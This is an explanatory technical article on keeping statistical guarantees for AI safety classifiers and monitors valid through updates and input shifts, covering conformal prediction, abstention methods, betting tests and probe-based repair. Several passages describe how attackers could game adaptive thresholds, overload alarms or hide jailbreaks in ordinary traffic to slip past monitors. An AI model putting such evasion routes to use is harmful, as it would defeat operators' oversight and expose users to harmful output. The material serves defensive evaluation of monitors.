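With 95% confidence in the update, 565 clean tests of version 2 are enough to reach 95%. The rule of three would require about 3,000 clean tests, but it doesn't rely on earlier beliefs.

In the last row, ten times as much good evidence about version 1 halves the confidence in version 2. This happens because the extra tests make it more likely that version 1 was perfect, and the assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that the update makes perfect versions in particular worse. Salako and colleagues say that such counterintuitive results should prompt assessors to check whether they have stated everything they know. An assessor with good reason to think that the update is equally safe whatever version 1's true miss rate can state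 that belief, and the method has a separate formula for a similar belief.

If the update tightens the classifier, φ can be very close to 100%. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, but they keep φ slightly below 100% because, in practice, an added safety component occasionally makes a system less reliable.

For a retrained classifier, 95% would be hard to justify. An operator would need about 59 comparable past updates with no increase in the miss rate to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such updates increase it. On the published set of 500 classical Chinese attacks, misses rose in three of Sangfor's six updates.

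Old records may also be unreliable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possible version of the record and using the lowest. If a log shows two failures but not which of two types each one was, the assessor would compare the confidence for zero, one and two failures of the first type.

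### Agreeing on the plan first

In 2019 the FDA proposed asking companies for a list of the changes they expected to make and a protocol for checking them. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such arrangements, called predetermined change control plans, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled medical software. Under this guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves a plan, the company can make these changes without a new application for each one.

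An update plan prevents bio-creep only if the tests it specifies do. The operator of a safety classifier could use the plan to set the margins, the versions to compare with, the error budget and the supply of fresh test data before the next red-team finding arrives. Once a patch exists, the operator may be tempted to choose whichever test it passes. Salako and colleagues similarly warn about assessors who choose their stated beliefs to get the most favourable result.

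Red teams also find faults that nobody planned for. For example, Anthropic's move to an exchange classifier changed the design, so it would have needed a separate review under a plan that listed only retraining.

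## How far does a guarantee carry over when the inputs change?

How much of a guarantee is left after a distribution shift depends on the type of guarantee and on how the inputs have changed.

A region guarantee covers every input in its region, so it holds however often each one appears. If the operator has proved that the classifier blocks everything in the region, the miss rate is at most the share of harmful inputs outside it. For example, Kezins and Ekka's box for GPT-2 contained 83% of new harmful prompts. If the box had passed its check, the classifier could have missed at most 17% of prompts like these. But if attackers switched to prompts whose vectors all lie outside the box, the limit on the miss rate would rise to 100%, even though the proof would still be correct.

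A statistical guarantee depends on the whole distribution of inputs, so it weakens as that distribution changes.

### Two limits on the damage

Let P be the old distribution of harmful inputs, Q the new one and A the classifier's admissible set. The miss rate was P(A) and is now Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. Since A is such a set,

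Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q).

Another limit uses the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times as common an input has become. If this is at most Λ for every input, then adding up over the admissible set gives

Q(A) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ Λ·P(x) = Λ·P(A).

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves both inequalities for the share of inputs that a classifier declines to judge, and the same proofs work for misses. Both inequalities assume that the classifier and the definition of harm stay the same.

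In the running example, version 1 misses 0.1% of harmful prompts. Suppose 10% of harmful prompts now come from a new attack that gets past the classifier half the time. The miss rate becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%. The total variation distance is at most 10%, because 90% of the prompts still come from the old distribution, so the first inequality gives a limit of 10.1%. The limit is about twice the true rate because it allows for an attack that always succeeds.

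The density ratio gives no limit here if the attack uses inputs that never occurred before, because P(x) is then zero and the ratio is infinite. It is more useful when familiar inputs become more common. The two limits can also be combined. For any chosen Λ,

Q(A) ≤ Λ·P(A) + Q(inputs that are more than Λ times as common as before).

The table applies all three limits to an old miss rate of 0.1%, assuming the mix of prompts within each attack stays the same.

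| Change in the harmful prompts | Total variation | Density ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new attack makes up 10% | 10.1% | No limit | 10.1% |
| A known attack grows from 5% to 15% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| A rare attack grows from 0.01% to 10% | 10.1% | 100% | 10.1% |
| A known attack grows from 5% to 15%, and a new one makes up 2% | 12.1% | No limit | 2.3% |

In practice, operators seldom know the distance or the ratio. If they notice that a trick has grown from almost nothing to 10% of harmful prompts, they know that the total variation distance is at least about 10%. But the guarantee needs an upper limit, and changes they haven't noticed could make the distance larger. Counting how often each prompt occurs doesn't help much because most long prompts occur only once. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and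 colleagues (2026) similarly criticize older bounds for relying on distances between distributions, because nobody can check those distances efficiently.

### Setting a threshold from old prompts

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, lets an operator choose an error rate and find a threshold that meets it. Suppose an operator has 999 harmful prompts that weren't used to build the classifier, and wants a miss rate of at most 1%. The operator sets the blocking threshold at the tenth-lowest score among those prompts.

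If the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among 999 harmful prompts, and prompts scoring below it get through, a new harmful prompt gets through only if its score is among the ten lowest of all 1,000. If the new prompt is equally likely to have any rank, the chance of this is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. For n prompts and a target rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

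The argument requires the 1,000 prompts to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so an operator who retrains it can repeat the procedure with harmful prompts not used in the retraining.

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 prompts the operator might have drawn. About one set in twenty gives a threshold with a true miss rate above 1.6%.

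Prompts from a new attack are not exchangeable with the old ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but the correct label for each input stays the same. It weights each prompt by its density ratio, which is the prompt's probability density under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. The threshold becomes the highest old score for which the new prompt and the old prompts scoring below that threshold together have at most 1% of the total weight.

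Suppose that 50 of the 999 prompts use the function trick and that the trick has grown from 5% to 15% of harmful prompts. Each of the 50 gets a weight of 3, each of the others gets about 0.9, and the total is about 1,000. If the lowest scores all belong to prompts with the trick, the threshold for a new prompt with the trick falls from the tenth-lowest score to the third-lowest. The two prompts below that threshold and the new prompt have a combined weight of 9, and adding another prompt with the trick would raise it to 12, above the limit of 10.

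If the trick was much rarer, the method may block every prompt that uses it. Suppose that one of the 999 prompts used the trick, and that it now makes up 10% of harmful prompts. Each prompt with the trick then has a weight of 100, so a new one has about 9% of the total weight, and the method blocks it whatever its score. If the trick could never have occurred in the old distribution, the ratio is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

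Large weights also make the old prompts less informative. The formula (Σw)²/Σw² is a common estimate of how many equally weighted prompts would be as informative. By this estimate, the 999 prompts are equivalent to about 825 when the trick's share grows from 5% to 15%, and to only about 92 when one prompt has a weight of 100.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using prediction ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. When the test data resembled the old data, the ranges contained it 90.2% of the time. This coverage fell to 82.2% when they made some types of measurement more common in the test data. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%, though the results varied more between runs. They knew the exact density ratio because they had created the shift themselves.

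An operator would have to estimate the ratio, for example by comparing unlabelled prompts from before and after the change. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the guarantee requires a good approximation of this ratio, which depends on many variables. In Leong's tests in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the estimate failed without warning for three of four safety classifiers.

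### Correcting the threshold after each decision

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method that doesn't need the density ratio. It sets each threshold as if the target were a working value αₜ, then adjusts that value according to the result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the real target, errₜ is 1 if the classifier missed the latest harmful prompt and 0 if it blocked it, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a target of 1%, each miss lowers the working value by 0.00495 and each correct block raises it by 0.00005, so one miss offsets 99 correct blocks.

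They prove that after T steps, whatever the inputs,

|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

If the working value also starts at 1%, the right-hand side is 199/T. The observed miss rate is therefore at most 3% after 10,000 harmful prompts and at most 1.2% after 100,000.

Most of this allowance is for miss rates far below the target, which occur when the classifier blocks too much. The proof implies a much tighter limit on misses alone. The working value never falls below −γ, so the number of misses is at most αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 0.01T + 3 in this example. In 10,000 harmful prompts there are at most 103 misses, even if attackers choose every prompt.

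The method can guarantee this because it blocks every request when necessary. Three misses at the start push the working value below zero, and the classifier then blocks everything until about 97 more harmful prompts have arrived. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, it blocks about 97,000 requests in that time. Anyone with three working attacks could therefore shut down the service for a while.

The guarantee also allows many misses in a short time. Suppose an attacker sends 4,000 crude prompts that the classifier easily blocks, and no other harmful prompts arrive. The working value rises from 1% to 21%, which makes the classifier less strict. The attacker can then get up to 43 disguised prompts through in a row before the classifier starts to block everything. The miss rate over the whole period is still only about 1.1%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls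 this a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

An operator could prevent this build-up by never letting the working value rise above 1%. The limit of 0.01T + 3 misses would still hold, because the cap only lowers the working value. The cap would also prevent more than three misses in a row, but it would cause more false blocks.

The method also needs the correct label after each decision. Gibbs and Candès tested it on predictions of county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, where the count soon shows whether a prediction was right. They leave delayed labels as an open problem. Leong notes that labels for safety classifiers typically don't arrive in real time. If nobody notices that a harmful prompt got through, the working value doesn't fall, and the limit covers only recorded misses.

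### When the update causes the shift

After an operator blocks the function trick, attackers have a reason to try something else. The new input distribution then depends on the classifier, so a distance or density ratio measured before the update may no longer apply.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes ordinary covariate shift, in which the new input distribution is fixed in advance, from feedback covariate shift, in which it depends on the data used to build the model. The paper describes a weighted method for feedback covariate shift, with weights that have to reflect how the new inputs depend on that data. This is feasible when, for example, the same people build the model and choose the new inputs, but an operator doesn't know how attackers will respond.

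Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds one input the classifier gets wrong can keep repeating it. If version 1 misses 0.1% of the prompts in the pool, an attacker who tries them at random will find a miss after about 1,000 attempts on average. The operator can block exact copies of that prompt once someone reports it, but the attacker may be able to get around the block by changing a word or two.

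### A guarantee against any input

Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless prove a guarantee for inputs that an attacker chooses with full knowledge of the classifier. The classifier may abstain, as in Feng's method, and it receives a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before selecting which ones to abstain on.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with labelled training examples and a batch of new inputs:

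1. Train a classifier that gets every training example right.
2. Look for another classifier of the same type that also gets every training example right, but disagrees with the first on more than a share ε of the batch, not counting inputs already set aside.
3. If there is one, abstain on every input where the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Each round sets aside more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the first classifier gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on at most a fraction ε of the batch. If it gave more wrong answers, the correct classifier would disagree with it on all of those inputs, and step 2 would have found that disagreement. This assumes that a correct classifier of the chosen type exists.

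The algorithm never abstains on a training example, because all the classifiers it considers agree on those. It therefore rarely abstains on new prompts from the same distribution, given enough training examples.

Suppose the classifiers are score thresholds, as in the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, and ε is 1%. The harmless training prompts score up to 300, the harmful ones score 500 or more, and the first classifier blocks scores of 500 and above. An attacker finds a harmful prompt that scores 420 and puts 50 copies of it into a batch of 1,000. The first classifier would allow all 50, but a threshold of 301 also fits the training data and would block them. The algorithm therefore abstains on every score from 301 to 499, and none of the copies gets through. If the attacker sends only five copies and nothing else in the batch falls in that gap, all five get through, because they make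 up 0.5% of the batch, which is less than ε.

A method that evaluates each input separately can't detect a cluster of near-identical inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. They found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each image, slightly changing one pixel in each copy. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that can abstain but doesn't use information about the batch, failed on these copies. A simplified version of their approach trains a second model to distinguish the batch from the training data, and abstains on inputs that this model clearly identifies as coming from the batch. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters.

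### What abstention costs

The guarantee requires a lot of data. With n labelled training examples and a batch of the same size, the share of errors in the batch and the share of ordinary inputs on which the algorithm abstains are each at most

ε = √((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the chosen type of classifier is. It is the largest number of inputs that such classifiers can label in every possible combination. For a linear classifier with k features, d is k + 1.

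With nine features, 95% confidence and ε = 1%, the formula requires about 4.6 million labelled examples and a batch of the same size. With 768 features, a typical size for the vectors of a small language model, both numbers rise to about 460 million. These figures come from a worst-case proof, so a particular problem may need far fewer examples. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some types of classifier, no algorithm can avoid the square root. For those types, halving ε takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much when the inputs don't change.

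The share of new inputs on which the algorithm abstains is at most the share of ordinary inputs on which it abstains plus the total variation distance between the two input distributions. This limit is too loose to be useful, because if a fifth of users switch to a language missing from the training data, the algorithm may abstain on all their prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven abstention can harm groups underrepresented in the data, and that collecting more diverse data is preferable in such cases.

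Waiting for the batch also delays decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking for offensive images once a day and removing them afterwards. A daily check wouldn't help if a chatbot had already given someone instructions for making a weapon.

Abstaining is harder for systems that act over time. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention to a system that imitates an expert and can hand back control when conditions change. A car, for example, can do this safely only if the driver is ready or the car's fallback still works from its current state.

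If no classifier of the chosen type is completely correct, the guarantee gets weaker. When the best one is wrong on 1% of both old and new inputs, no method can always keep both the error rate on new inputs and the abstention rate on old ones below √(0.01/8), or about 3.5%. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give an error limit that shows the trade-off:

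error ≤ λ_new + (λ_old + best old error)/η + ε.

Here η is the permitted abstention rate on old inputs, and λ_old and λ_new are the error rates of the classifier that does best on both distributions together. If all three error rates are 0.1%, abstaining on up to 5% of old inputs limits the error to 4.1% plus ε, and abstaining on up to 10% limits it to 2.1% plus ε.

### Limits on computation

Even with enough data, searching for a classifier that disagrees can take too long. Klivans and colleagues compare this kind of abstention with a cruder kind that accepts or rejects a whole batch. They prove that, without assumptions about the training data, an efficient algorithm for either task gives one for the other. Both tasks are probably intractable even for linear classifiers, because an efficient method would also solve a learning problem that researchers have been unable to solve efficiently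 for decades.

There are two known ways around this obstacle. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give faster algorithms for training data with a simple mathematical structure, such as independent random bits, but real prompts lack such structure. Klivans and colleagues show that learning linear classifiers becomes tractable for any training distribution if the algorithm can obtain labels for inputs it chooses. An operator could have people label prompts, but they might be unable to label a vector the algorithm chooses if no known prompt produces it.

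In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no external filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Updating the filter for such a model would not fix this as long as the filter remained much faster than the model.

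Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, so the theorem doesn't show that any current model has this weakness. They still see the result as a warning against relying on filters that have no access to the model's internals. The paper has since appeared at a 2026 machine-learning conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

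In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) tested several kinds of filter on a range of language models, using adversarial prompts. Harmful outputs became rarer as the filters used more computing power, but their rate levelled off above zero. This is consistent with a practical limit but doesn't establish one, because a better filter might have lowered the rate further.

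*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) also argues that nobody can promise a perfect guardrail in general, but that some policies can be enforced exactly. A monitor that sees every action a program takes and can stop each one can enforce any policy that lists the forbidden actions. For example, if every call has to pass through the monitor, an operator can guarantee that an AI agent never calls a particular payment tool, whatever prompts attackers write. The operator can't guarantee in the same way that the agent never makes a harmful payment, because the monitor would first have to determine which payments are harmful.

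## Can a deployed system detect that its guarantee has lapsed, and restore it?

A statistical guarantee can lapse without any visible failure, so operators monitor their classifiers. They can check whether the inputs or the classifier's scores have changed, or whether its error rate has risen. Only the error rate shows directly whether the guarantee still holds, but measuring it requires correct labels for some of the traffic. Inputs and scores are much easier to monitor because they need no labels.

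Inputs can change without affecting the error rate. At the start of a school term, a chatbot may receive far more chemistry questions, and its classifier may handle them all correctly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give an example with handwritten digits in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They blurred the images, drew zigzag lines over them or moved the digits sideways. People can easily see all three changes, and moving the digits looks the mildest, but it was the only one that consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the chosen tolerance of 10%.

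### Betting against the guarantee

Suppose an operator claims that a classifier misses at most 1% of harmful prompts, and people label some of the harmful prompts as they arrive. If the operator repeats an ordinary statistical test after every prompt, the total chance of a false alarm keeps growing, as it does when testing many updates. An anytime-valid test keeps this total below a chosen limit, however often the operator checks.

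One such test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the miss rate is above 1%. Each harmful prompt multiplies her wealth by

1 + λ(x − 0.01),

where x is 1 if the classifier missed the prompt and 0 if it blocked it. The number λ sets the size of the bet, and she has to choose it before seeing the result. The table shows five prompts with λ = 4.

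| Prompt | Result | Multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Missed | 4.96 | 4.76 |
| 3 | Blocked | 0.96 | 4.57 |
| 4 | Blocked | 0.96 | 4.39 |
| 5 | Missed | 4.96 | 21.77 |

If the true miss rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 4.96 = 1, so she can't expect to make money. Her wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The operator therefore raises the alarm when her wealth reaches 20, which happens here at the fifth prompt.

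If the miss rate is 5% from the start, this test takes about 90 harmful prompts on average to raise an alarm. At 2%, it takes more than 800, even with a bet suited to that rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds that its method's expected delay depends inversely on how far the error rate has risen.

A later rise is harder to detect because the gambler loses money while the classifier works well. After 1,000 correct blocks she has almost nothing left, and it would take 28 misses in a row to bring her wealth to 20. The operator can avoid this by starting a new test at every prompt and raising the alarm when any test reaches the limit. The limit must then be much higher, because a limit of 20 guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 prompts, according to a 1971 result that Podkopaev and Ramdas use. With a limit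 of 10,000, that average is at least 10,000 prompts, and the test still detects a rise to 5% within about 240 harmful prompts on average.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use related bounds to compare the current error rate with the old one. Their test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current rate exceeds an upper bound on the old rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Late labels delay the alarm but don't invalidate it. In one simulation, 1,000 old examples put the upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured old rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. Those margins would be far too coarse for a guarantee of 0.1%, but the operator can compare the current rate with a fixed limit instead, as the gambler does.

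The main difficulty is finding enough harmful prompts to label. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers sampling at random would need to read about 90,000 requests to find 90 harmful ones.

### Ranks instead of errors

Conformal test martingales, another family of betting tests, check for any change in the data. Each new example gets a strangeness score, such as the difference between the model's prediction and the correct answer. Its p-value, p, is the share of examples so far that are at least as strange. If the new examples resemble the old ones, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects stranger examples can multiply her wealth by 1.5 − p, which raises it by 40% when p = 0.1 and lowers it by 40% when p = 0.9.

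These tests can't reliably distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two gradual changes, only one of which made the classifier much less accurate, and the gambler's wealth behaved similarly in both. If the change came before monitoring began, the test has no normal data to compare with. The changed data can also become the baseline over time, and the gambler's wealth then starts to fall again.

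*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) aims to avoid unnecessary alarms by adjusting the weight of old examples as the inputs change. In the paper's example, a model predicts which patients will develop sepsis. If more young adults arrive at the hospital, the method gives young adults in the old data more weight and raises no alarm. If the new patients are much older than those in the old data, the method raises an alarm because weighting can't make up for the missing examples. It also raises one if a new microbe makes children more seriously ill. A separate test of the inputs helps identify the cause, because it detects a change in patients' ages but not a new microbe.

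For a safety classifier, a familiar attack that has become more common corresponds to the young adults, and an attack unlike anything in the old data corresponds to the much older patients. The method still needs correct labels for new examples, and its guarantee against false alarms depends on the weights being accurate. Prinster and colleagues have corrected their theory to add a necessary assumption they had originally left out.

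### Four classifiers and five shifts

Score monitors don't need labels. Leong tested one on four safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller ones based on the language model DeBERTa. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. For every possible threshold, it calculates the share of each group that scores below that threshold, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 95% of the early prompts score below 0.3 but only 60% of the latest ones do, the largest difference is at least 35 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when this difference is larger than in nearly all of 50 test streams without a shift.

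Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered collections. Leong ran every combination of classifier and collection 20 times at each window size, for a total of 800 runs. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and none on a matching stream without a shift. In the rest, it raised a false alarm before the shift or on the matching stream. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 inputs after the shift. The table shows delays averaged over both window sizes.

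| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long conversations | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The results are from a single-author preprint, and they measure changes in scores, not in accuracy. The altered prompts were mostly harmful, so the scores should rise sharply even if the classifier gets every prompt right. An alarm may therefore mean that the classifier has detected an attack. In the long conversations, the software also cut off each text after 1,000 characters, so in two-thirds of them the classifiers received only harmless text.

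The monitor did worst on the attacks that matter most, the ones that fool the classifier. Leong collected 22 prompts that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier. DeBERTa gave most of them scores close to those of harmless prompts, and its monitor detected them in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard's monitor detected the same prompts in 14 of 40 runs, because Llama Guard gave most of them high scores.

Attackers can also hide in ordinary traffic. In a simulation, the monitor detected attacks 80% of the time only once they made up about 20% of the stream. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, but took about 930 inputs. Its false-alarm rate on more varied traffic reached 100% in one experiment and hardly changed in another, and Leong didn't resolve the discrepancy.

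Varied traffic also caused problems for the original DeBERTa monitor. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on a representative sample of this traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong did not include the other classifiers in this test.

### Why the weights disappeared

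After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt using weighted conformal prediction, which gives each prompt a set of plausible labels. The system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. The set should contain the right label 90% of the time, a figure called coverage. To estimate each old prompt's weight, the system trains a simple classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their vectors. An old prompt that looks like a new one gets a large weight.

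This failed because the vectors have between 768 and 4,096 coordinates, while there were only 300 old prompts and 200 new ones. With so many coordinates, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of this size. It separated the old and new prompts perfectly for three of the four safety classifiers, so it rated none of the old prompts as similar to the new ones. Every weight fell to the permitted minimum of 0.1, and because equal weights have the same effect as no weights, the adaptation had no effect.

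An operator could easily miss this, because equal weights give the largest possible effective sample size, 300 out of 300, which would normally mean that the old prompts are still representative. In a test with no shift, one model's classifier separated two random halves of the same data with 94% accuracy, but it did no better than chance on prompts it hadn't trained on.

Leong then reduced the vectors to 32 numbers each, which preserved most of their variation. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, the weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again, and with 128 they collapsed for both classifiers.

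Even 89.5% coverage doesn't restore the old guarantee. The weighting theorem doesn't apply here because the labels changed as well as the inputs: the old prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful. Leong also didn't measure how often the system abstained. Abstaining means returning both labels, which always counts as correct, so a system can reach 100% coverage by abstaining on everything.

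### When the model underneath changes

Some classifiers read the internal vectors of the language model they protect. If the operator updates the model but not the classifier, the classifier receives different vectors for the same prompts. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied how much change such a classifier can tolerate. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the vectors of Qwen language models, then added noise to the vectors without retraining the classifier.

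The classifier's ROC-AUC, the probability that a toxic comment scores above a harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and the classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its wrong answers. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

Sahoo and colleagues say the noise turns each vector by about 1°, but their formula implies about 31°. It gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, while the original vector has length 1. They also report a collapse after adding the same small vector to every comment's vector. That should move all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged, so the collapse is hard to explain. The noise was also artificial, and they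 acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

The old test results don't apply to the new combination of model and classifier, whatever the size of the effect. The operator knows when the update will happen, so they can rerun the labelled tests on this combination before release, without waiting for a monitor to raise an alarm. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier at every model update.

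A separate classifier that takes only text as input is less exposed to model updates. It still classifies a given text the same way, although the updated model may produce different answers for it to classify.

### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, train small probes on a classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that its verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy. The training labels come from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, which applies the policy to each example. One probe checks admitted items for misses and another checks blocked items for false blocks, because each verdict can be wrong in only one way.

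If the estimated probability of an error is above 50%, the system reverses the verdict. On the WildGuardMix dataset, this caught 35% of the harmful items that Llama Guard 3 had missed and cut the false-block rate from 4.1% to 2.6%. On another dataset, it caught 70% of the missed harmful items, but the false-block rate rose from 4.9% to 8.0%. Adding the system tightens the classifier only if it reverses decisions to admit and leaves decisions to block unchanged.

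The probes can also estimate the error rate without new labels. Suppose that of 1,000 admitted items, 900 each have a 1% chance of being harmful and 100 each have a 20% chance. The classifier has missed about 9 + 20 = 29 harmful items. The estimate holds only if the probabilities are accurate for current traffic, and a new attack may make them inaccurate. The monitor therefore uses a rise in doubtful verdicts as a reason to check, not as a measured error rate.

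Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten attack campaigns against Llama Guard 3, each based on a type of harm they had left out of the probes' training, such as fraud or disinformation. After 2,000 ordinary items, the campaign's share of the traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The monitor detected the campaign in all 100 runs, typically once the campaign's share had reached 11.5%. By then, about 420 campaign items would have arrived.

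A simple comparison of score distributions, similar to Leong's, also detected all 100 attacks, typically at a share of 13.4%. It raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, while the probe-based monitor raised 14. The probes' main advantage is therefore that the operator can use them for repairs.

### Repair the probe, then the classifier

After an alarm, the operator labels 300 items of current traffic, retrains the probes and tests them on another 300 labelled items. The repair passes if the share of harmful items caught is at most 5 points lower than before the attack, and the false-block rate is at most 5 points higher. If it fails, the operator can label more items, up to four batches. The operator fine-tunes the classifier itself only after that.

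In 100 simulated attacks, 79 repairs passed, 64 of them on the first attempt. The new probes caught more harmful items than the old ones in only 44 of those 79 repairs, so in many cases the labelled test mainly confirmed that the system still worked.

The test is rough. In one case, only 47 of the 300 items were harmful, so each one changed the share caught by about 2 percentage points. A system that caught 35 of them failed, one short of the number needed to pass. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier only in this case. On its own, the fine-tuned classifier blocked too many harmless items in four of five training runs. With retrained probes, it passed all five times on a larger set of 2,820 items. The original classifier with retrained probes also passed on that set, so fine-tuning may not have been necessary.

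Several attacks in a row are harder to handle. After each repair, the monitor treats the current mix of traffic as normal, and the repaired system's test result becomes the standard for the next repair. Small losses can therefore add up, as they can under Sangfor's release rule. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of attacks, and in two of them the last attack raised no alarm. In one of those two, attacks already made up more than half of the traffic the monitor treated as normal.

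### What to do after an alarm

No alarm restores a guarantee, but some give the operator a stronger reason to withdraw it than others:

| Alarm | What it indicates | What could restore a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs changed | The old test prompts may no longer be representative | New labels, or old labels with accurate weights |
| Scores changed | The traffic, the classifier or the model beneath it may have changed | New labels for the current system and traffic |
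| Labelled error rate above the limit | The old bound no longer holds, unless this is one of the permitted false alarms | A repair that passes a new labelled test |

A region guarantee still holds when the traffic changes, but if it is about a model's vectors, it needs a new proof after that model is updated.

While people collect labels, the operator can lower the blocking threshold. This can't raise the miss rate on current traffic, but an operator who doesn't know that rate won't know the new one either. Anyone can trigger a score alarm by sending many crude harmful prompts, so if the alarm automatically lowers the threshold, attackers can increase the number of false blocks.

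The system can instead abstain on uncertain requests and hold them for human review. This works for a chatbot if users can wait, but an agent in the middle of a task first needs a safe way to pause.

Reviewers should also read some requests with low harm scores. Suppose the classifier admits a million requests a day and the reviewers have time for 2,000. They read a random 1,500 of the 15,000 highest-scoring requests and a random 500 of the other 985,000. If they find 30 harmful requests in the high-scoring group, that group probably contains about 300. If they find none in the low-scoring group, up to 0.6% of it could still be harmful by the rule of three, which is about 5,900 requests. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the low-scoring group, so a tight new bound requires many more labels from it.

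Once the new tests pass, the operator can consider removing the temporary measures, provided the tests included harmful prompts that only those measures blocked.
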